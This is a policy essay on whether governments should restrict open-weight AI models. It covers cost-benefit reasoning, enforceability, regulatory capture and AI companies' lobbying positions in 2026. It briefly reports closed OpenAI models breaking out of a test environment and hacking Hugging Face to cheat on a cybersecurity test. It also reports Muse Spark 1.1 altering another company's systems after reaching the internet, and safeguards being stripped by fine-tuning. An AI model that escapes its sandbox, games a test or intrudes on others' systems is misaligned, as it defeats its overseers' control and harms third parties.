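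No misuse of that size has happened yet. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, which confirms that the refusals were gone but does not show that a novice could make the virus by following the instructions. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's open model in real attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

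In July 2026, closed OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This is close to the autonomous hacking Aschenbrenner had in mind, but it is a poor argument against open models, because one of them helped investigate the attack. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models. The work required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards interfered because the companies behind them could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

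The US government's most abrupt intervention, the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also concerned closed models. It came without a vote in Congress or a preceding catastrophe, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the security side of the government can act very suddenly. But the government soon partly relented, and the order could work only because Anthropic still held the weights.

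An incident would probably increase pressure to restrict open models most if investigators could trace it to an open model and show that the attacker could not have done the same with a closed model or without AI. Officials who are rushing to respond may not require evidence that the attacker needed an open model.

### Why a ban would not have to be watertight

The usual objection to banning an open model is that nobody could enforce the ban. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw many things they cannot eliminate, including guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. Anyone who wants a dangerous open model has to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from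 a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those services. He expects a banned model to end up on the dark web alongside stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies will not look for it.

How much pressure on suppliers would achieve depends on who the dangerous users are. An unskilled attacker might well give up if every convenient service dropped the model, but a foreign intelligence agency would not, nor would a criminal gang with servers in a country that ignores American requests. MacCarthy admits that offshore use is the real gap and hopes cooperation with China on narrow, technical dangers would close it. Pressure on suppliers would also do little about models small enough to run on a laptop.

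MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test all advanced models and ban the ones that fail. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during security testing because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less just because it will be open, yet the American government's voluntary reviews exclude open models. He also thinks that requiring foreign developers to pass American tests before they can reach American customers would give the American government something to bargain with in talks with China.

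### The argument for leaving open models alone

A ban in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from publishing. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that a ban may even make oversight harder. If people lose access to open models and get nothing in exchange, Gomes expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, which nobody monitors. A government could oversee more of these users by offering an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and build checks into the chips that run the models.

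There is evidence that people evade restrictions. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also mentions that the US Justice Department dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But neither example shows that restrictions increase total harm, because many other people may have obeyed them. Employees' use of prohibited AI tools is also a poor guide to how bioterrorists would behave.

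Gomes makes a better point, that keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee its safeguards will hold. Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, using ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private still helps, because the company can inspect what its customers are doing and cut them off.

Restrictions can also deprive defenders of models they need. In an August 2026 industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need comparably capable models. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this, but it is only one case, and the attackers were not using an open model.

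Restricting open models would also hurt businesses that use them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that companies can save money over the long term by building on open models instead of paying a closed provider for each use. A car or a rescue drone can also run an open model on board, without waiting for a reply from a data centre. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want tighter rules on Chinese models, but they found that the United States lacked open models that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Amazon has since released Ergo, but it trails the best Chinese models.

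Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs left Americans with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese carmakers came to dominate markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful for estimating the economic harm a ban would do. It is of little use for judging the danger a ban might prevent, because nobody can download a car and turn it into a cyberweapon, as they might with an open model.

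An open model can also win influence for the country it comes from. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models to the telecoms equipment that Chinese firms sold to poorer countries with cheap state credit. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled company, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later had to bring in Huawei, another Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power. Such equipment is also expensive to remove. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to take it out of rural American networks, then had to find another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished.

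Sharma thinks open models could create a similar dependence. The weights are free, but users may come to rely on Chinese cloud services, chips and training, and above all on the next release. This gives China a reason to keep publishing, and the United States a reason to act before American firms and foreign governments are too committed to switch. Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is shallow for now, because a ministry that uses a Chinese model can move to an American one within months. Sharma recommends that the United States offer good open models of its own, with affordable computing power, instead of trying to block the Chinese ones.

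Other critics doubt that restriction would preserve an American lead. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues more cautiously that export controls can gain time and still matter for chipmaking equipment, but cannot determine who leads once open releases have spread the know-how around the world. Another article in Just Security objects that an export control on open weights would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Gaining time still has some value, though, and how much depends on how dangerous the models are.

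### How openness changes what a state can control

Governments may also care whether they could take over AI development if they had to. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about what AI systems can do from openness about how they work. Openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely, because a government can see when and where to step in. But when developers publish their science and code, many groups in many countries can build similar systems, which leaves a government with less to seize.

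Any government can download Kimi K3 and measure how good it is at hacking, as the British and American testers did. But seizing the offices of its developer, Moonshot, would not give anyone control over copies that others have already downloaded.

Bostrom also gives a reason why a powerful state might tolerate open models. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining advantages are computing power and data, and governments can control computing power to some extent. Openness could therefore favour countries that are already rich and well supplied with chips. The United States, which can restrict Nvidia's exports, fits this description better than any other country. But Bostrom adds that if advanced AI turns out to depend more on one final clever idea than on hardware, openness would help a small group that happened to have the idea.

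Bostrom also argues that the drawbacks of openness are smaller early on, because anything published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway. A government could therefore welcome open models for years and later oppose them without contradicting itself. Its tolerance in 2026 is only weak evidence of what it will do when models are much stronger. The same is true of companies, and Bostrom notes that a company's policy of openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI if the company can reverse it.

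### One inequality for both arguments

Both arguments fit into a single comparison. A government gains by restricting an open model when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *B* + *C*

*p* is the probability that someone will use such a model to cause serious harm, *L* is the size of the loss if that happens, and *s* is the share of the expected harm that the restriction would prevent. On the other side, *B* is the benefits the country gives up, such as cheaper software and influence abroad, and *C* is the cost of enforcement.

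Suppose a government is considering a rule that bans anyone in the country from publishing or hosting a certain kind of model. The numbers below are invented and cover one year. They are meant to illustrate how the result changes between the two cases.

| | Equivalent foreign weights are already public | The country has the only such model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
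| Loss if it happens (*L*) | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected harm (*p* × *L*) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share the rule prevents (*s*) | 5% | 80% |
| Harm prevented | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Lost benefits plus enforcement (*B* + *C*) | $3 billion + $0.2 billion | $3 billion + $0.2 billion |
| Net result | Loses $2.7 billion | Gains $4.8 billion |

The danger is the same in both columns, but the result differs because an attacker in the first case can download the foreign model instead. With these numbers, the rule breaks even when it prevents 32 per cent of the expected harm. The lost benefits might well be larger in the second case, since nobody could use a foreign substitute, but the rule would still be worthwhile even if they doubled to $6 billion.

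Few countries will stay in the second case for long. If foreign developers publish an equivalent model after three months, the rule prevents 80 per cent of the harm for a quarter of the year and 5 per cent for the rest. The average is about 24 per cent, too little to justify the cost. If they take eight months, the average is 55 per cent, which is enough. The break-even point is a little over four months. Measured lags between closed and open models range from about three months to eight, so two officials could accept every other number here and still disagree about the rule because one trusted Raschka's figures and the other trusted CAISI's.

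A rule that expired as soon as an equivalent model appeared would do better. In the three-month case, it would prevent about $2 billion of harm and cost $0.8 billion, because the costs would stop when the benefits did. This favours a delay before release over a permanent ban, at least for a government that can tell when a foreign model has caught up.

Mild restrictions also do well. A government that keeps a foreign model off its own computers protects only its own data and systems, but *s* is high for that narrow harm because the government controls those computers. The restriction's other drawbacks are small, since private firms can carry on as before. A government can therefore ban a model from its own offices and leave it legal everywhere else without contradicting itself.

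The two sides mainly dispute *s*. MacCarthy and Peng could agree on the danger and value of open models and still reach opposite conclusions, because MacCarthy thinks that pressure on hosts and cloud companies would stop a large share of misuse and Peng thinks it would stop almost none. The signatories of the industry letter accept that the risk is real but dispute the remedy. Brookings also disputes the danger, saying that those who call for restrictions on Chinese models offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security.

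Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a much larger *L*. If the loss were $50 trillion instead of $500 billion, the expected harm would be $1 trillion a year, and a rule that prevented a third of one per cent of that harm would be worth the cost. Someone who believes that superintelligence could decide a war therefore has little reason to argue over how easily a ban could be evaded.

That reply fails if Gomes is right that restrictions can push users into places where nobody supervises them, or if the industry letter is right that they weaken defenders more than attackers. In either case *s* could be negative, meaning the restriction causes more harm than it prevents, and a larger *L* then strengthens the case against restriction. So the most important question is whether a restriction reduces harm at all, and there is little evidence on that. The smuggling case and the Gartner survey are evidence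 of evasion, and nobody has yet compared the harm that open models cause in similar countries with and without a ban.

### What officials want

The inequality treats a government as a single person who adds up national gains and losses, but officials also have careers to think about. An official who allows a model may have to explain that decision to a congressional committee if somebody later uses it in an attack, while one who blocks a useful model is less likely to hear from the entrepreneurs who might have built something with it. This favours caution, especially just after an incident. It also favours visible measures, because an official who banned a model can point to the ban after an attack, even if the attacker got a copy from abroad and *s* was close to zero.

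But officials can also be blamed for a ban. Besides Microsoft, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Meta, signed an industry letter against broad restrictions, and they would complain to any official who ignored them. In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. They wanted to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Chinese retaliation would harm the country and so belongs in *B*, whereas an angry industry is partly a political problem for the administration. Disclosure would probably prevent little harm, but it would be easy to require and would let officials say they had done something.

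Government agencies also have their own interests. The Commerce Department runs the chip licences and the Entity List, while the Treasury runs most sanctions. After Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would both be on the table. When either tool could address a problem, each department may prefer its own, because the one that leads gains staff, money and influence. This rivalry could produce overlapping restrictions, or a long delay while the departments argue. It is hard to say how much it has mattered for open models, since officials do not usually give it as a reason.

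The interests of a state and its officials tend to diverge most when a restriction's popularity doesn't match its usefulness. For example, delaying the public release of a powerful American model by a few months might be worth a lot by the inequality above, but it would annoy developers immediately, and nobody could point to an attack it had prevented.

### What each view predicts

The security argument and the rivalry argument lead to different expectations, which later events can check.

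| Question | If security matters most | If rivalry and cost matter most |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a serious attack with an open model? | Binding rules on release or hosting within months | Money for defence and prosecution of the attackers, while open models stay legal |
| Which models do new rules cover? | Any model above some level of danger, domestic or foreign | Mainly those of a rival country |
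| What does a country do when its own open models lead the world? | Keeps the best weights at home | Publishes them to win users abroad |
| What happens when a rival publishes an equivalent model? | The restriction stays, and the government seeks an agreement with the rival | The government relaxes the restriction |
| How far behind are open models by 2028? | A year or more, perhaps the couple of years Aschenbrenner expected | Months, as in 2026 |

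If officials act mainly in their own interests, restrictions should follow scandals more closely than test results, and governments should prefer easy, visible steps. Some measures are weak evidence either way. A ban on government purchasing is consistent with every view, and a limit on chip exports may reflect rivalry with China even if no official is worried about open weights.

In July 2026, Uren wrote that the Trump administration "seems certain" to put Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. He also suspected that the golden age of capable open models was ending, partly because he doubted that Beijing would tolerate easily misused models for long. By November, US officials had still not punished Chinese AI companies, although the rule of November 16 made it harder for those companies to rent American chips. The two House chairs asked for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems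 and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, which would not affect most private use. American policy so far seems closer to the rivalry view, with considerable concern for cost.

The Chinese evidence fits the security view somewhat better. After Beijing proposed in October to restrict exports of leading models and of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The timing suggests that the proposal influenced Alibaba, though a company can also have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. Moonshot did publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model has weaker offensive hacking abilities. Releasing a model with those abilities weakened lowers *p* and keeps most of *B*, so a government has less to gain from a ban if its developers can do this reliably. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm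 Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive hacking material out of training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method yet removes the risk completely.

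## Which AI companies gain from restrictions on open models

Officials hear about the drawbacks and dangers of open models largely from companies with money at stake. Companies that sell access to closed models compete with free downloads, while companies that sell chips or cloud computing earn money when people run a model, no matter who made it.

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises President Trump and used to be his "AI czar", thinks self-interest explains the closed companies' warnings. In July 2026 he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing"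 and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

### Butter, margarine and bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they should govern. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the idea, argues that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established firms would often rather have a rule that keeps newcomers out than a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it.

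Firms also care about how the state treats other industries' products. Stigler's example was that butter producers want to suppress margarine, which people buy instead of butter, and to encourage bread, which people eat with it. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to want restrictions on open models such as Kimi K3, because customers can use them instead of the two companies' own models. Nvidia has a reason to want open models encouraged, because it sells chips that run them.

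Capture can succeed even when a rule does more harm than good overall. A rule worth $1 billion a year to one company might cost 20 million customers $60 each. The company will hire lobbyists to get it, while few of the customers will notice.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a different kind of alliance in a 1983 article about bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups favoured laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists thought selling drink on Sundays was wrong, and the bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted a day without legal competitors. The Baptists supplied the public argument, so politicians could vote for the law without mentioning the bootleggers.

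An argument can be right even when its supporters are self-interested. Sunday drinking may have done real harm although bootleggers gained from the bans on Sunday sales, and an open model may be dangerous even if Anthropic would gain from its removal. An executive can also sincerely fear engineered viruses while owning shares that would rise if K3 disappeared.

The specific rules that supporters of restrictions ask for are usually better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. A lab that cared only about safety would want the rules to cover its own models too, while one that cared only about sales would want them to cover only other developers' models.

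### Why a company would give a model away

In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky observed that smart technology companies try to "commoditize" their products' complements, the things customers buy alongside them. If the complements become cheap, customers can spend more on the product. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, applies the phrase to Microsoft and Meta, which he thinks have good business reasons to publish weights.

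A made-up example shows who gains. Suppose a developer's model costs $1 per job to run, and the developer can charge $3 per job as long as nobody else offers an equally good model. If the developer publishes the weights, competition from other hosts lowers the price to $1.20. Usage quadruples, and the developer hosts a quarter of the jobs. A chip maker earns 40 cents of profit on every job, whoever runs it.

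| | Developer sells access | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Jobs per year | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Developer's profit, before training costs | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Chip maker's profit | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

Publishing its model costs the developer $1.8 billion a year and brings the chip maker an extra $1.2 billion. Customers gain about $4.5 billion, if demand rises steadily as the price falls. By the same numbers, a closed developer could gain up to $1.8 billion a year, at the expense of the chip maker and customers, if the government managed to remove an equally good model that someone else had already published.

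A company that sells a complement to its model, such as chips, can still earn more by selling access to the model than by publishing it. A company that both developed the model and made the chips would earn $2.4 billion by selling access and $1.8 billion by publishing. Publishing would earn it more only if it made more than 60 cents on chips for each job. A chip maker gains most when somebody else pays to train the model and then gives it away.

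Whether a developer earns more by keeping its model closed also depends on how the model compares with its rivals'. Suppose better rivals leave it only 50 million jobs at $3 each, for a profit of $100 million. It could earn twice as much by publishing the weights and hosting a quarter of the 4 billion jobs, even with no chips or adverts to sell. This may be why Moonshot switched to open weights after its first closed model had a poor reception. K3's licence requires large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot, which lets it recover some of the income it gives up. In the example, a fee of 10 cents on each job run by other hosts would bring the developer another $300 million if the hosts absorbed the fee.

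### The letter of July 24

Companies had to take sides in July 2026, when K3's success led US officials to discuss sanctions and other curbs on Chinese developers. Twenty-five companies and groups published an open letter on July 24 urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the first signatories. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft steered the letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote about it in his first post on X.

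OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon had not signed. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the first three, as leaders in closed models, would gain most from a crackdown on open ones.

The division did not last long. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amazon had joined by August 2, when Willison counted 235 signatories. AI Central's *Cui Bono* put the number above 270 within two weeks of the launch. Anthropic did not sign.

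Signing the letter committed a company to very little. The letter does not mention China or any Chinese developer. It defends distillation as a normal technique but acknowledges that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. A company could therefore sign it and still ask the government to punish Moonshot for copying.

OpenAI may have done something like this. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later Times report, based on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry, which said that the two companies had cited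 national security. It also said that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised a response by phone and private message because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. The Decoder quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, who called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

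In July, according to PPC Land, Axios quoted an unnamed source who said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months to propose banning open-source models.

These reports rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may work for the labs' competitors, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. They are still fairly good evidence that both companies sought curbs on Chinese rivals, because the Times had several sources and OpenAI did not deny it when responding to the paper. They are weaker evidence that either company wanted to ban open models in general, because only the Axios source described such a proposal, without naming a lab.

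OpenAI's public statements on open models have been mixed. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). But its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists who asked about a ban that "having more models is a good thing", according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that the company had not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

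Less than two weeks before the letter appeared, Lambert had worried that open models had no central economic champion. Nvidia and Microsoft soon took on that role, and the administration held off on a crackdown for the time being. In Stigler's theory, small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Here there were rich companies on both sides, so the theory does not imply that closed labs must win.

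### Amodei's reply

In a post Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a model is open, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the Chinese army and security services could use. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier in this way, but that stopping American businesses from using them would achieve nothing because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He admits a ban would protect American AI companies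 from competition, but says this was never his goal.

He asks for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open models widen access and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

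All three measures could help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects what it spent on training. Lambert calls the campaign against distillation "the definition of regulatory capture". He argues that acting on Anthropic's accusations would amount to banning nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, and that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it says, the company should be able to secure its own service. Anthropic says distillers are hard to stop because they use large numbers of fake accounts, and it often cannot identify them until they have already copied a great deal.

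It is also unclear whether K3 owes much to such copying. Moonshot denies it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped train K3.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has motives besides protecting its sales. Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese models, which Anthropic would have had good reason to support if it cared only about sales. He had long held that view, according to Forlini, so the criticism in July does not explain it. His opposition would be weaker evidence if Anthropic was also lobbying privately for curbs on Chinese models, as the Times reported. Anthropic's request for testing is better evidence, because testing would apply to its own models and could delay them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also joined more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI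 companies in asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. A slowdown would reduce those companies' growth, though it might also protect their lead.

### Would testing every capable model restrict open ones?

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for mandatory testing that differ on what should happen when a model does badly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of research that would make the other three worse. One option is an agency that could fine a developer or prohibit further releases if tests found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first.

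OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue, while OpenAI later endorsed a milder one.

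Anthropic argues that such testing would not apply to most open models. Its framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university or a small startup would be exempt. In August, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies while favouring smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

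Thresholds that exempt the smallest companies remove the worst of their cost disadvantage. If testing cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $100 million, but 2 per cent for one at Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, it would be less than 0.02 per cent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls thresholds the right structure in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), but adds that AI labs should not set them alone.

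The thresholds would also exempt a developer that trained a very capable open model while earning and spending little, although Amodei called in his July post for tests of *all* sufficiently capable models. Anthropic suggests in its framework that regulators might later set a threshold based on capability instead, which would end this exemption but subject more small developers to the rules.

Testing could restrict open models more than closed ones if testers take safeguards into account. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether a model poses a significant risk "even taking active safeguards into account", and OpenAI wants evaluations to cover a system's safeguards as well as its abilities. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at hacking. The closed model's developer can point to its refusals, its monitoring and its power to ban users. An attacker can remove the open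 model's refusals and run a copy that nobody monitors, so a careful tester would have to judge the model with its refusals removed. The open model could therefore fail a test that the closed one passes.

Some open developers already test models with the refusals removed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open family of models whose developers give outside evaluators access to such a copy of each candidate, review each candidate by hand, and can block its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns against borrowing tests designed for closed models, and cites evidence that removing a model's safeguards reduces safety more in larger models. If so, testing would burden the largest open models most.

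Whether that counts as capture depends on how dangerous those models are. If the stripped version would help someone cause a pandemic, the test has worked as intended, even if Anthropic profits from the result. Özcan and colleagues worry about the opposite unfairness, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little.

Testing delays could do harm even if every model eventually passed. Sacks expects a testing agency to cause long waits that China would not impose on its own companies. He mocks the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Lambert expects longer waits for open models because closed companies lobby more effectively. There is a little evidence of unequal access to the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the government's voluntary testing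 framework and sent in edits. But Reflection AI, an American startup that plans to publish open models, also attended a meeting about the programme in June and argued for exemptions.

Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if big chains find it easier to comply. The comparison is too favorable to regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, which few companies can afford.

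A mandatory test would probably stop some of the most capable open releases by American companies if the government tested models without their safeguards and could block their release. OpenAI's version of the test would mostly cause delay and bad publicity. Neither test could prevent Moonshot from publishing models in China, but OpenAI also asks federal agencies in its blueprint not to use frontier systems that nobody has evaluated.

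### How well revenue predicts a company's position

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open models. The table compares the two for ten companies.

| Company | Main sources of revenue | Position and conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to closed models | Signed the letter late; wants mandatory evaluation without a power to block; reportedly lobbied for curbs on Chinese models |
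| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Did not sign; opposes a ban; wants mandatory testing, chip controls and action on distillation; reportedly lobbied for curbs on Chinese models |
| Google | Advertising and cloud services | Signed late; keeps its best Gemini models closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed at the start; kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish version 1.2 |
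| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Steered the letter |
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed at the start; founded an alliance for open security tools |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud services | Signed late; published Ergo in December |
| Mistral | Models and services for businesses | Signed at the start; publishes the weights of leading models |
| Moonshot | Access to its models, and deals with large hosts | Publishes the weights of leading models; denies distilling K3 |
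| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Published many Qwen models but kept its latest flagship closed |

One simple rule is that a company signs the letter unless its main business is selling access to its own closed models. On July 24, this rule fit six of the eight American and European companies in the table, all except Google and Amazon. By August 2, it fit seven, all except OpenAI. The fit is good, but eight companies is a small sample, and it is easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known.

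OpenAI had reasons to sign besides public relations. A closed lab can gain from restrictions on its rivals and still fear the agency that would enforce them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer. It had needed to work "very closely" with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a few weeks after a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

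Amazon and Microsoft have reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions on open models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so both would share in the profits if open competitors disappeared. But both also run cloud services that sell access to many models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers both Claude and open models, and The State of AI argues that anything that narrows its catalogue is bad for business. Selling computing power seems to have mattered more to the two companies than their investments.

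Revenue alone explains less about Mistral and Moonshot, which earn their money from models and publish them anyway. They do so partly because neither has the world's best model, so neither could charge the highest price for a closed one, and publishing brings them users and attention. The same reasoning suggests that an open developer will be tempted to close its best model as it catches up. Alibaba's latest release fits that pattern, though Chinese policy may also have influenced it. Alibaba also wants to raise its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold, to $100 billion, within five years, which gives it a reason to charge for its best models.

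Companies that keep their best models closed can still release weaker ones openly. OpenAI published open models in August 2025, the same week it released the closed GPT-5. *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (Gordon, 2025) described the open release as an effort to catch up with China's AI boom. Giving away a weaker model costs little if customers will still pay for the better one. Google also gives away weaker models, under the name Gemma. A company can therefore truthfully say that it supports open models while keeping all its frontier models closed.

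### Meta's change of course

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose policy changed while its main source of revenue did not. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to AI models was not its business. Meta earns its money from advertising, and cheap AI helps it run its apps. It also did not want to depend on another company's closed model the way it depends on Apple's rules for iPhone apps.

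A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and he was spending heavily on a new research group. In 2026 that group released Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta then signed the July letter on the first day and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

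Advertising paid for Meta's AI throughout, so revenue alone can't explain these changes. Meta may also have been concerned about safety, or wanted to recover some of the cost of much more expensive research. It now offers Muse Spark to outside developers, and the more it earns from them, the more it would lose by giving the model away. Lambert had less faith in Meta under its new AI leadership, though he still thought it would benefit from wide access to AI. Anyone who predicted from Meta's business model in 2024 that it would keep releasing its best model openly would have been wrong within two years.

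### Lobbying and election money

Political spending is another sign of what companies want, but very little of it concerns open models directly. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. These totals are little evidence that the closed labs can outspend their opponents. But they don't measure how persuasive each company was, and much of Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects, such as children's safety online.

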